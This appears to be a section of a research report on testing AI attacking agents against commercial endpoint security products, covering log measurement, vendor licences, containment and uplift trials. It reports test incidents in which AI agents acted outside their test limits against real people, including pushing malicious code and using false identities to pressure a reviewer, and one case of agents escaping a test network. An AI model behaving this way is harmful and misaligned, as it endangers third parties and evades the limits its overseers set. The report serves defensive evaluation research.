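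Monitoring can still detect attackers who use stolen credentials. AISI's advanced monitoring flagged agents that repeatedly tried to assume credentials, and OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from unusual identity activity. Agents may be easier to catch this way than human attackers, because few employees try hundreds of things an hour. To catch them, a company needs to monitor its accounts and cloud services as well as its endpoints, as XDR products do.

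These cases show that attackers can succeed without defeating EDR, but not how often they do. Lin and colleagues claim that most real breaches involve methods such as reusing stolen credentials, exploiting unpatched flaws and deceiving users, citing 2025 reports by the security company Mandiant and the telecoms company Verizon. Attacks that use these methods don't necessarily avoid EDR, since a sensor may record what the intruder does after logging in. To measure the share of attacks that do avoid it, incident responders would have to record which machines the attacker used, whether each had a working sensor, and what the sensor reported. If that share were high, an agent's skill at finding exposed keys and unmonitored machines might matter more than the skill BypassGym measures, which is getting a program past EDR.

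## Why results against a live product are hard to measure and repeat

Vendors design EDR logs for security analysts rather than researchers, and they keep changing their products. An evaluator may therefore struggle to tell what stopped an attack, and may get a different result from the same attack a few days later. Prinos and Brush ran into both problems in May 2026, when they ran 20 automated attacks on a small network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR.

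The study compared defences, so it kept the attacker the same and varied the product's rules. A test of attacking agents would vary the attacker and keep the rules the same, but it would depend on the same logs and the same changing product.

### Twenty attacks on eight machines

The network had seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. They belonged to two groups with separate accounts, so the attacker had to steal credentials in one group to reach the other. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing product from Horizon3.ai. Prinos and Brush work for the company, so they have an interest in showing that tests with NodeZero are useful. However, one of their most important points, about how Defender records blocks, comes from Microsoft's documentation.

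The study ran four experiments, each starting with a baseline attack by NodeZero on the network with no added rules. Two defending agents then separately chose rules to switch on, and NodeZero attacked again after each round of changes. One agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other ran Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. The four baselines and 16 later attacks took place over nine days. NodeZero took 2,388 actions in total, and the researchers collected about 207,000 records from Defender.

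The study is useful here as evidence about how well anyone can measure an attack on a commercial product. It doesn't provide a success rate for AI attackers, and Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings apply to attackers that run on language models or to other vendors' products.

### Logged blocks and real blocks

For some of its blocking rules, Defender's searchable log keeps only one record per process per hour, with the time of the first event. If a rule blocks the same process at 10:05, 10:20 and 10:50, the log shows one block at 10:05. An evaluator who counts the records will therefore undercount the blocks by an unknown amount.

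Two of the rules that the defending agents chose most often show why blocking is hard to measure. One, which tries to prevent credential theft, fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to extract credentials, a ratio of 15%. The other, which restricts ways of running commands on other machines, fired 47 times against 66 relevant actions, or 71%. These ratios can't be treated as block rates because neither rule logged a block within 60 seconds of a matching action. The median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes.

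The two rules seem to have missed that window for different reasons. The credential rule mostly fired on harmless activity. Ordinary Windows background services triggered 38 of its 55 events, and software that manages cloud machines triggered another four. The other 13 came from various system processes, including command-line programs that an attacker could also have used. Even if NodeZero caused all 13, the log would contain only 13 relevant events for 370 attempts, or 3.5%.

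By contrast, 35 of the other rule's 47 events came from NodeZero's own programs or from processes it had started. That rule probably caught the attacker, and throttling may have hidden further blocks. An evaluator who looked only for blocks within 60 seconds would have judged both rules ineffective.

Prinos and Brush also compared Defender's log with the attacker's. NodeZero recorded 15 actions in which its code reached the target but something prevented it from running. For 13 of these, Defender's log contained a block on the same machine within five minutes before or after. The researchers conclude that 13% of the interventions were missing from the log, but that is only two of the 15, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 40%. Some of the 13 matches may also be coincidences, since a ten-minute window can easily include an unrelated block when a product is blocking hundreds of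 things.

Percentages from these logs need the same caution. The study reports detection rates of 96 to 100% and prevention rates of 0 to 3% for the four baseline attacks. These can't be shares of the attacker's actions, so they don't show that Defender noticed almost everything the attacker did and stopped almost none of it. The four baselines contain 9,880 events by this count, about four times as many as the actions NodeZero took in all 20 attacks. One baseline has a prevention rate of 0.0% despite 111 blocks.

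Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. It attributes 69% of the credential rule's events to the main Windows service process in one place and 89% in another. It gives the number of attacks after the baselines as both 16 and 19. The two rules fired 102 times, but the table of blocks contains only 51 rule events, exactly half. Some firings may have come from rules that were only logging, or one count may include duplicates. These discrepancies show how easily people can miscount events in these logs, though they don't undermine the main findings.

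In a test of attacking agents, throttling could make a blocked attack look as if the product had ignored it, and an alert about a Windows service could make an unnoticed attack look detected. Evaluators can reduce both errors by comparing the product's log with the agent's record and the logs on each machine. Prinos and Brush collected all three, partly because some events on a machine don't reliably reach Defender's central log.

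### Which part of the product stopped the attack

In Defender XDR, Microsoft controls the autonomous layer that works alongside the customer's rules. This layer can contain an account, for example by preventing it from opening files on other machines. Customers can exempt specific accounts but can't see how the layer reached a decision.

The autonomous layer made between 28.6% and 100% of the blocks, depending on the experiment and the defending agent. The lowest figure comes from one attack with only seven blocks. Across all 16 attacks after the baselines, the layer made 4,707 of 4,758 logged blocks, or 98.9%. Rules the agents had chosen made the other 51.

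The autonomous layer's 98.9% share of blocks is probably too high, because the log limits how often it records blocks by the rules but not blocks by the autonomous layer. If every logged rule block stood for ten real ones, the autonomous share would fall to about 90%. Each would have to stand for about 92 for the rules to account for half of all blocks. One decision to contain an account can also lead to many blocks if the attacker keeps trying to use it. The autonomous layer was clearly important, but its share of blocks doesn't measure how much it hindered the attacker.

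The fourth experiment shows that total blocks can be misleading, because the agent that changed nothing had by far the higher total. That agent, running Foundation-Sec-8B, only switched off a protection that was already off by default. Defender then logged 926 blocks in a single attack, all from the autonomous layer. The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on three protections, and Defender logged 42 blocks in two attacks.

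A test of attackers also needs to separate these causes. An agent may fail because of a customer's rule, the autonomous layer, a strong password, or its own badly formed command. A rule will probably work the same way next month if the customer doesn't change it, but the autonomous layer may not. A failure caused by a badly formed command is not evidence about the product.

An evaluator could switch off the autonomous layer to measure the rules alone. But Microsoft's default is full automation, so the result might not apply to a typical company. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the contributions of the rules and the autonomous layer side by side, and switching off individual components in extra runs to see what each one adds.

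### Drift and carry-over

The autonomous layer's activity varied widely between attacks. The table gives the number of containment blocks in each experiment's baseline attack and in the last attack for each defending agent.

| Experiment | Baseline | Last attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
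| 4 | 71 | 34 | 924 |

All four baselines used the same network and attacker, with no added rules. Prinos and Brush point out that containment blocks rose from 111 in the 18 May baseline to 991 in the 20 May baseline, although nobody had changed the configuration in between.

The number of blocks may not have risen, however. The study's table gives 991 for the first experiment and 111 for the second, so blocks fell if the numbering follows the dates. The researchers may have numbered the experiments out of chronological order or swapped two figures. The baselines differ ninefold either way, but only a rise would fit the idea that the product reacted more strongly as alerts built up.

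Part of the difference may also come from what Defender recorded. New types of containment event appeared during the nine days, and the baseline counts include one of them.

The same attack can turn out differently when it is repeated against a live product. The product may change over time, for example because the vendor updates it (drift), or one attack may affect how the product responds to the next (carry-over).

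In the early trials, alerts carried over from previous attacks accumulated and raised the machines' risk ratings. Defender then contained accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's actions so early that several attacks in a row produced almost no data. An evaluator who didn't know about the old alerts might have concluded that the attacker was very weak or the defence very strong.

Restoring each machine to a saved state doesn't solve this problem, because the alerts and risk ratings are stored in the vendor's cloud. After the second experiment, Prinos and Brush began doing a full cleanup between attacks, resolving the alerts, reconnecting isolated machines and resetting the risk ratings. They had to release contained accounts by hand, because Microsoft offered no automatic way to do it.

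They credit this cleanup with the much lower baselines in the third and fourth experiments. This is plausible, but it can't explain all the variation in containment. The attack with 924 containment blocks came after they introduced the cleanup, and containment still increased thirteenfold from that experiment's baseline, even though the defending agent hadn't effectively changed the rules.

The attacker may account for some of this variation. NodeZero doesn't always act in the same order, use the same credentials or work at the same speed. Defender contained essentially one account, the one NodeZero had used to enter the network, so an attack that relied heavily on that account could produce many more blocks. Each experiment also had only one baseline attack. Without several attacks on the same day under the same conditions, nobody can tell how much of the difference between days is ordinary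 variation.

Changes to the product during a study can make equally capable agents score differently. Suppose an evaluator tests two such agents, one in the first week and the other in the second, and the vendor improves the product in between. The first agent might succeed in 60% of its attempts and the second in 40%. If the evaluator alternated between the agents throughout both weeks, each would face both versions of the product and succeed about half the time.

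Alternating between agents helps less with carry-over, because a noisy agent may make the network harder for the next one to attack. The evaluator would also need to clean up after each attack and randomize the order of the agents. Repeating one fixed attack every few days would help show whether the product had changed.

### Realism against repeatability

To make a test repeatable, an evaluator can try to keep the product from changing. Prinos and Brush partly did this by switching off Defender's cloud-based protection and the upload of suspicious files, because Microsoft updates its cloud detection independently of the experiment. The product they tested therefore lacked some of its normal protection. The autonomous layer, which did most of the blocking, could still change because they left it on its default setting.

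With the cloud features off, an evaluator can compare two agents under similar conditions. But a company that uses those features has more protection, so both agents may do better in the test than in a real attack on that company. Their ranking might also change with the features on, if one agent uses programs that only the cloud service recognises.

Testing with the cloud features on is closer to real use, but the vendor can update the product at any time and may learn from the test. If the product uploads an agent's program for analysis, it may detect a similar program the next day. A second laboratory could then run the same agent and get a lower success rate, although the first laboratory made no mistake. Detection doesn't always improve that quickly, since most of the passing programs that BypassGym replayed still worked one to four weeks later.

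An outside researcher can save a virtual machine but not a copy of the vendor's cloud service. The more a product depends on that service, the less likely it is that anyone can test the same version again. A test of the complete product therefore gives a good estimate of the risk on that day, but its result is a poor basis for comparing models tested months apart.

Using a new customer account for each attack would remove the leftover alerts, but the account would lack a real company's history. Prinos and Brush list the presence of users and the build-up of activity among the conditions a result depends on. Nobody did ordinary work on their lab machines, so the experiments couldn't show how often a strict rule would interrupt employees.

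As a compromise, evaluators could test against the restricted product to compare agents, and against the complete product on several dates to estimate real risk. The difference between the two sets of results would also show how much protection the cloud features add.

Such a test, with two agents making ten attempts each in both conditions, would require 40 attacks. At the one to two hours that NodeZero needed, these would take 40 to 80 hours for one product in one configuration. That excludes time for cleanup and for restoring test software that the product has deleted, as happened in BypassGym. Comparing six products would take 240 to 480 hours. Researchers also have to pay for the products and the cloud machines. Prinos and Brush acknowledge that the cost of commercial tools keeps many researchers from doing this work, apart from any limits in the licence terms.

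### EDR tests before AI agents

Researchers had no agreed way to test EDR even before AI agents could carry out attacks. Karantzas and Patsakis (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, describe their study as the first systematic assessment of real endpoint products in the scientific literature. Advanced persistent threats are attackers who try to stay undetected in a network for a long time.

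According to Prinos and Brush's summary, Karantzas and Patsakis tested eleven commercial products against four attack scenarios, and most of the products neither blocked nor logged most of the attacks. This is good evidence that owning a well-known product didn't guarantee protection in 2021. But four scenarios are too few to estimate how often a product would stop attacks in general, and vendors have changed their products a lot since then. Karantzas and Patsakis also called for more research on false alarms and on how quickly products respond.

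Prinos and Brush's findings about logs also affect how to read the older study. An attack that reaches its objective shows that the product failed to stop it, but a missing log entry is weaker evidence that the product failed to detect it. The log may not record everything the product did.

Other researchers have studied detection rules instead of running live attacks. Virkud and colleagues found in 2024 that the rules of three products covered about half of the ATT&CK techniques. This finding is much easier to check than the outcome of an attack, because anyone with the same rules can repeat the count. But rule coverage doesn't show whether an attack would succeed, because a rule may fire too late, the customer may not have switched it on, and an autonomous layer might stop an attack that no rule covers.

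The EDR Telemetry Project carries out controlled actions on a computer and publishes the telemetry that each product records. This makes vendors' claims easier to check, but the project tests only default configurations, so a company that has changed the settings may get different results.

### The MITRE evaluations

The best-known independent tests are MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, in which MITRE imitates a real group of attackers step by step and records what each product reports. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls this an open-book test, because MITRE names the group months in advance and vendors can prepare their products. Vendors may also reconfigure their products during the test, and MITRE marks the results that follow a change.

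A marketing manager at one security vendor refers to a "MITRE mode", a version of a product with settings nobody would use in normal operation. Prinos and Brush say the public results don't show exactly which settings vendors changed to improve their scores. A good result therefore shows that a vendor can get its product to detect a known attack. A customer with ordinary settings who faces an unfamiliar attack may get much less protection.

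MITRE publishes counts for each step rather than scores or rankings, and vendors turn these counts into percentages for their advertising. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so dividing detections by steps could give a rate above 100%. IT-Administrator notes that MITRE has since changed its measures several times, so results from different rounds aren't comparable. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many security staff struggle to interpret the results.

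Even an accurate detection rate doesn't account for false alarms. After the 2024 round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations, their general manager, William Booth, said some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates, according to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. Such a product might detect many steps of an attack, but analysts could easily overlook the real alerts among the false ones.

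Detecting many steps of an attack doesn't necessarily lead to a response either. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 16,400 detection results from 37 vendors. Prinos and Brush cite its conclusion that an alert about a single step is too uncertain for a product to act on, so the product has to connect the steps before it can respond effectively. An agent could therefore trigger an alert at most steps and still reach its objective if nothing connects the alerts in time.

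The latest round of MITRE's Enterprise evaluation with published results dates from December 2025. MITRE lists 11 participants: Acronis, AhnLab, CrowdStrike, Cyberani, Cybereason, Cynet, ESET, Sophos, Trend Micro, WatchGuard and WithSecure. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 30 participants in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round.

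Prinos and Brush name six vendors that the research company Gartner counts as market leaders and that together hold 57.7% of the enterprise market. The three vendors that withdrew are among these six, so the latest round covers only half of the leaders and has no result for Microsoft, whose product Prinos and Brush studied. Only eight of the 19 vendors on MITRE's list for 2024 took part again in 2025.

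SentinelOne (2025) said it withdrew from MITRE's test to focus on its product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it wanted to use its engineering and testing resources differently. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE tries to make the test harder each year and may have gone too far in 2025. If vendors are more likely to stay away when they expect poor results, the published results will make the market look better than it is. The companies' statements don't show whether this happened.

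In the 2025 round, MITRE included attacks on cloud systems for the first time and gave more weight to blocking attacks and to alerts that help analysts act. These changes make the results more useful to a company choosing a product but harder to compare with those of earlier years. MITRE faces the same choice between realism and repeatability as Prinos and Brush, though its rounds are a year apart and theirs were a few days apart.

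### Newer independent tests

In September 2026, the British testing company SE Labs announced a rival programme called PIVOT. Its participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. Human testers imitate known attackers and follow each attack from start to finish, Poireault reports. SE Labs says the results will show whether a product only identified an attack, interrupted it before it could do serious harm, or detected it but let the attacker continue.

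BypassGym's pass-or-fail results don't make these distinctions. SE Labs plans to publish its results in January 2027, after showing the evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester. Vendors also learn about gaps in their products before publication. This is good for customers, but some of the weaknesses may no longer exist when the results come out.

In its 2026 test, the Austrian testing company AV-Comparatives tried 14 products against 50 attack scenarios that ran from a phishing email to data theft. Eleven products reached the 92% needed for its highest certificate. The company's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) concludes that strong protection already exists against attacks that use tools built with AI.

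AV-Comparatives and BypassGym measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the agents' high success rate in BypassGym. AV-Comparatives used AI to help build the attack tools, whereas BypassGym let an agent study a failure and try again. The AV-Comparatives scenarios also covered whole attacks, not just one stage, so a product had several opportunities to intervene.

The certificate is also less precise than the 92% threshold suggests. If all 50 scenarios counted equally, a product would need to handle at least 46 of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for 46 successes out of 50 is 81% to 98%, so the test can't reliably separate a product just above the threshold from one just below it. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the three products that fell short, so a product missing from the certified list may have failed, or its maker may not have taken part.

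Each of these tests produces a result for one period, but the products keep changing. In *The times, they are a-changing*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Liles (2026) proposes continuous independent testing instead. Customers would then have recent results, and testers would detect sudden changes in a product sooner. But to compare one month with the next, testers would have to repeat some attacks, and vendors would gradually learn to recognise them. Testers could keep a small set of attacks constant and regularly replace the rest, much as exam boards reuse a few secret questions to compare one year's students with another's. However, a cloud-connected product may send data about the attacks to its vendor, so the repeated attacks would be much harder to keep secret than exam questions.

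## Legal, safety and disclosure limits on testing

An evaluator who solved these measurement problems would still have to check whether the vendor allows the test. The licence terms of several leading EDR products restrict who may test them, for what purpose, and who may see the results. The evaluator also has to keep a capable attacking agent from reaching systems outside the test environment while the product stays connected to its vendor. After the test, the evaluator has to decide how much to publish about the attacks that worked.

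### What the licences allow

Under CrowdStrike's terms, customers may not conduct "stress tests, competitive benchmarking or analysis" or "publish any performance data", but they may compare its products with others for internal use. A hospital could therefore try several products before buying one. A university that published a ranking of AI agents by how often they got past CrowdStrike's sensor would appear to break the terms. An AI developer might break them even if it kept its results private, because CrowdStrike's definition of internal use excludes the development of any product or service.

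Under SentinelOne's *Solutions Addendum*, last revised in May 2026, customers may not "probe, scan, or test the efficacy or vulnerability" of the platform unless they are considering a subscription and coordinate the test with SentinelOne. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025) has no such general ban, but customers may use the software only internally and may not publish "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests", including those a contractor runs for them.

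Users of Microsoft's Defender application need the company's written approval before disclosing benchmark results. The application requires a Microsoft 365 subscription, and companies that buy Defender for Endpoint may have a different agreement.

| Vendor | Running a test | Sharing the results |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | No stress tests or competitive benchmarking, but internal comparison allowed | No publication of performance data |
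| SentinelOne | Only with the vendor, before a possible purchase | No disclosure to any third party |
| Palo Alto Networks | Internal use only | No publication |
| Microsoft, Defender application | No general ban on benchmarking | Only with written approval |

Other clauses affect the design of a test. CrowdStrike forbids customers from using its products to develop malware, and Microsoft has a similar rule for the Defender application. In BypassGym, agents revised their attack programs after a product stopped them, and a vendor could describe this as using the product to develop malware. A test that allowed one submission and gave no feedback would be easier to defend.

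BypassGym did not include CrowdStrike, SentinelOne or Palo Alto Networks. Yuan and colleagues don't explain their choice of products, so the licence terms may or may not have influenced it. They also don't say whether the six vendors they tested had approved publication.

A bank that uses software from one of the three vendors that ban publication, such as Palo Alto Networks, could test an AI agent on its own protected network and learn a lot about its own risk, but it couldn't publish the result for other banks to use. Some of the best evidence on whether benchmark scores predict success against EDR may therefore already exist inside companies.

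### Access and independence

A free trial is the simplest way to get access, but it gives the vendor considerable control. SentinelOne limits trials to 30 days unless it agrees otherwise in writing. A study on BypassGym's timetable, with two weeks of attacks and repeat tests up to four weeks later, could take six weeks, which is longer than the default trial. SentinelOne also requires prospective customers to discuss their results with it and treats what they learn by using the product as confidential. CrowdStrike has to approve an evaluation and can end it at any time without giving a reason, so an evaluator could lose access before finishing the tests.

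SentinelOne can also supply a set of malware samples or an isolated environment to run them in. This saves work and reduces the risk of an accident. But because the vendor chose the samples and already knows them, a high detection rate would be weak evidence of how the product handles a program that an agent has just written.

Testing laboratories can publish results that ordinary customers can't. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2026), for example, covers only Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR. Vendors then advertise the results they like. Palo Alto Networks' *Cortex XDR is the only endpoint security market leader certified in both* promotes two certificates from AV-Comparatives and calls the tests "unbiased". The tests may well be fair, but readers see them without the results that the company's licence keeps private.

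A vendor's control over publication can distort the evidence even if every laboratory does honest work. Suppose a product stops half of all attacks, many laboratories each run 20 attacks against it, and the vendor approves publication only when the product stopped at least 12. About a quarter of the laboratories would get that result by chance. In their published results, the product's average success rate would be 64%, compared with a true rate of 50%.

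Cooperation also has advantages, because the vendor can check that the evaluator has set up the product properly and may provide records that customers can't see, such as those showing why an autonomous component contained an account. Without the vendor's help, an evaluator may misconfigure the product and wrongly attribute the poor result to the product.

The tester and the vendor could agree on the conditions in writing before the first attack. The vendor would get time to correct factual errors but could not veto publication, and the report would state who paid for the test and who chose the settings. Existing licences allow this. For example, CrowdStrike's standard terms don't apply to a customer who has another valid agreement with the company. A vendor that expects a poor result may still refuse to sign, so the products in such tests might be better than average.

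### Keeping the agent in and the product connected

The safest place to test an attacking agent is an isolated network. But a cloud-connected EDR product loses part of its protection when it can't reach its vendor. If the evaluator leaves that connection open, an agent that takes over the protected machine may be able to use it too.

A compromise is to let the test machine contact only the vendor's servers. SentinelOne requires something similar for its malware samples, which customers may run only on machines that can reach its management server and have no link to a production network. This greatly reduces what an agent could attack, but the agent can still reach the vendor's cloud, which other customers depend on. Microsoft's *For Online Services* terms forbid customers to use its services to try to gain unauthorised access to any service or network. An evaluator with permission to attack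 only the test machines could break that rule if the agent attacked the cloud service.

In BypassGym, the agent worked in a separate container and never operated the protected machine directly. Yuan and colleagues describe their test machines as isolated, but they gave the products 24 hours to update automatically for the later repeat tests, so some route for updates must have existed. They don't explain how they restricted it.

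A test of a whole attack can't fully isolate the machine the agent has taken over, because the agent has to send it commands and use it to reach other machines. The agent may also need a connection to the language model, which often runs on the developer's servers, and access to software it would normally download. The evaluator can keep the model's connection outside the simulated network and copy common tools into the network beforehand. This makes the test safer, but an agent that would have found a better tool online may do worse than it would in a real attack.

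### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's tests took harmful action on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, aimed at real people and organisations.

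In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a human reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence about how often either model would behave this way, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

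The agents already had a permitted route to the internet, so they did not break out of AISI's sandbox. In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test network. AISI thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain their behavior.

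The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Monitoring the agents' actions during the test might have stopped the behaviour days earlier.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and evaluators will have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. AISI has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

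On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its own cyber evaluations, as iTnews also reports. AISI concludes from its own incident and those at Anthropic and OpenAI that capable agents may cause harm during internal research, not only when people deliberately misuse public models.

These incidents suggest that evaluators should not rely on an agent to respect the limits of a test. For an EDR test, the evaluator needs a separate safety monitor outside the simulated network. The product under test can't serve as that monitor, because the test measures whether the agent can get past it.

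A safety monitor that interrupts attempts also makes the success rate uncertain. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts. It completes 6, the EDR product stops 8, and the safety monitor stops the other 6. The agent's success rate is 30% if all the interrupted attempts would have failed and 60% if they would all have succeeded. An evaluator who counted the interruptions as wins for the product would report the lower figure and make the product look better than the evidence supports. Reporting the interruptions separately and giving both figures is safer.

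### How much to publish

A detailed account of a successful attack helps the vendor fix its product, but it also helps attackers copy the method. If the evaluator withholds the details, other researchers can't check whether the attack worked as claimed.

Yuan and colleagues plan to release BypassGym's source code and complete experimental data after peer review. They will withhold the licensed products, login credentials, raw payloads, and any ready-to-run attack programs. Another laboratory with its own products and payloads could repeat the experiment, but it couldn't rerun the programs that passed.

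They don't say whether the released data will include the programs' source code. If it does, withholding the finished versions offers little protection, because an attacker could build them from the source. If it doesn't, readers will have to trust the recorded results for each program.

Yuan and colleagues see a similar trade-off in security products' messages. A precise reason for a block helps a defender find the malicious behaviour, but it also shows an attacker what to change. In BypassGym, detailed feedback added few successes, so the results are only weak evidence that it helps attackers. Removing the expert material had a larger effect, so a published explanation of a working method might help attackers more.

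In staged disclosure, the evaluator gives the vendor the full details, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. AISI did something similar after its incident when it notified GitHub, the software platform its agents had misused, before disclosing the incident publicly. The two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left behind.

Staged disclosure works best for a specific fault that an update can remove. A gap in detection may take longer to close, because the vendor has to recognise the attack without blocking legitimate software, and an agent may be able to write a different program that uses the same method. Most of BypassGym's successful programs still worked weeks later, so a delay of one month may be too short. But after a long delay, the published result describes a product that customers no longer run.

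A government body could instead test in confidence, give the attack programs and logs to the vendors, and publish only a summary. AISI is a plausible candidate because AI developers already let it test models with their filters switched off. It could measure how an unrestricted model performs against a complete product without revealing the method to attackers. However, outside researchers couldn't check the analysis for mistakes, which are likely when product logs are as hard to interpret as those Prinos and Brush collected. A second approved laboratory could help by independently rerunning a sample of the confidential attacks, much as AISI intends to have METR review its July incident.

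Evaluators can report the success test, the number of attempts, the dates, the product's version and general configuration, and whether anyone responded to alerts, all without describing any attack method. These details make a result much easier to judge. Evaluators could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files, a short code that changes if the files change. If the files become public later, readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that they are the originals.

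Customers need success rates for named products to decide what to buy, but attackers could use the same figures to decide where to start. Testers could instead publish the range of success rates across unnamed products and send each vendor its own results. Readers would then learn how well agents do against EDR in general, but a hospital couldn't use the range to choose between two products.

### The case for testing only in simulation

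Testing agents only against simulated defences avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers can build a defended range from open-source tools, disconnect it from the internet and publish the whole design. They need no vendor's permission, and they don't produce programs that are known to work against products in use. They can also repeat the same test a year later, which is almost impossible with a live product.

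These limits are a good reason to run most tests in simulation, but a weak reason to run all of them there. A simulated defender lacks the commercial sensor, the vendor's cloud analysis and the autonomous components that did most of the blocking in Prinos and Brush's study, so getting past it doesn't show that an agent would get past a commercial product. Even results against real products transfer poorly, since in BypassGym a product's record against standard attack programs didn't predict its record against the agents.

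Simulation alone doesn't solve the containment problem either. AISI's agents were supposed to attack simulated networks, but they were able to target real people because they had internet access. Evaluators can restrict that access in any kind of test, so a live-product test with a restricted connection to the vendor could be safer than a simulation with open internet access.

A few tightly controlled live tests could show how far to trust the simulations. Evaluators could run several agents of clearly different ability on a simulated range and then, with the vendors' written consent, against a few commercial products. If the agents that did best in simulation also did best against the products, evaluators could use simulation for more of their routine comparisons. They would need to repeat the live tests from time to time, because simulated results might no longer predict live ones after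 a product update.

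## What evidence would show operational uplift

Operational uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with an AI system and what the same attackers would achieve without it, given the same targets, time and budget. An agent's success rate is only half of that comparison. If an agent reaches its objective in 40% of attempts on networks protected by EDR, a criminal group that already succeeds 40% of the time would not succeed more often with the agent, although it might save time or money.

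The baseline for measuring uplift has to be what the same attacker could do without the agents. BypassGym's baseline is unmodified payloads, which represent an attacker who makes no effort to avoid detection, so it can't show how much the agents would help a skilled attacker.

### Different attackers, different baselines

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a scale of five attacker levels, from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. The same agent can help one level a lot and another hardly at all. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts, a novice who would succeed in 1% gains 39 percentage points by handing it the attack, while a criminal group with a 35% success rate gains five. A state team that succeeds 70% of the time would do worse if it handed over the whole attack, but it might use the agent for the slowest parts.

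The baseline should also include the tools attackers already have, such as search engines, public attack code and older AI models. Comparing a new model against a baseline without AI measures AI's total contribution, but a company deciding whether to release the model has more use for a comparison with the best freely available model, which measures what the new one adds.

The same study separates efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). Suppose a group makes 20 attempts a year and succeeds in 30% of them, which gives six successes. With AI it makes 100 attempts and succeeds in 20%, which gives 20 successes, more than three times as many despite the lower success rate.

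The researchers built nine models of cyber risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, AI raised the estimated risk. However, the researchers had no measurements linking benchmark scores to real attacks, so nine experts estimated the link for one risk model, and language models imitating experts estimated it for the others. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Tests on protected networks could replace some of these estimates with measurements.

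### Trials with human attackers

Human uplift trials compare people's results with and without access to AI. In an early trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security, attempted two hacking challenges of similar difficulty. They had an hour for each challenge, first without a language model and then with Meta's Llama 3 405B.

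Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model, and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone attempted the challenge without the model first, so practice may have improved their results with it. Some sessions also ran into scheduled meetings, which may have made those results worse. If half the participants had started with the model, Wan and colleagues could have separated its effect from the effect of practice.

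RAND ran a more rigorous trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomly gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the harder of the three attack chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical experience.

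The estimates from RAND's trial were generally not statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. If 20% of novices could complete a chain without AI and 38% could with it, a trial would need about 99 novices in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result. RAND's trial had 157 participants in total, across different skill levels.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, and attackers might gain more from models without safeguards.

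The human trial's results soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, whereas participants in the human trial had eight hours. The runs cost less than $20 in total, and the prompts required no real hacking knowledge.

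This is strong evidence that agents had made the challenges much easier, but it didn't come from another randomised trial. The researchers operated the agents themselves and stepped in when a process froze, so they didn't test how many novices could do the same. One agent also benefited from changes that a different model had left on the target, so a fresh attempt may take longer and cost more.

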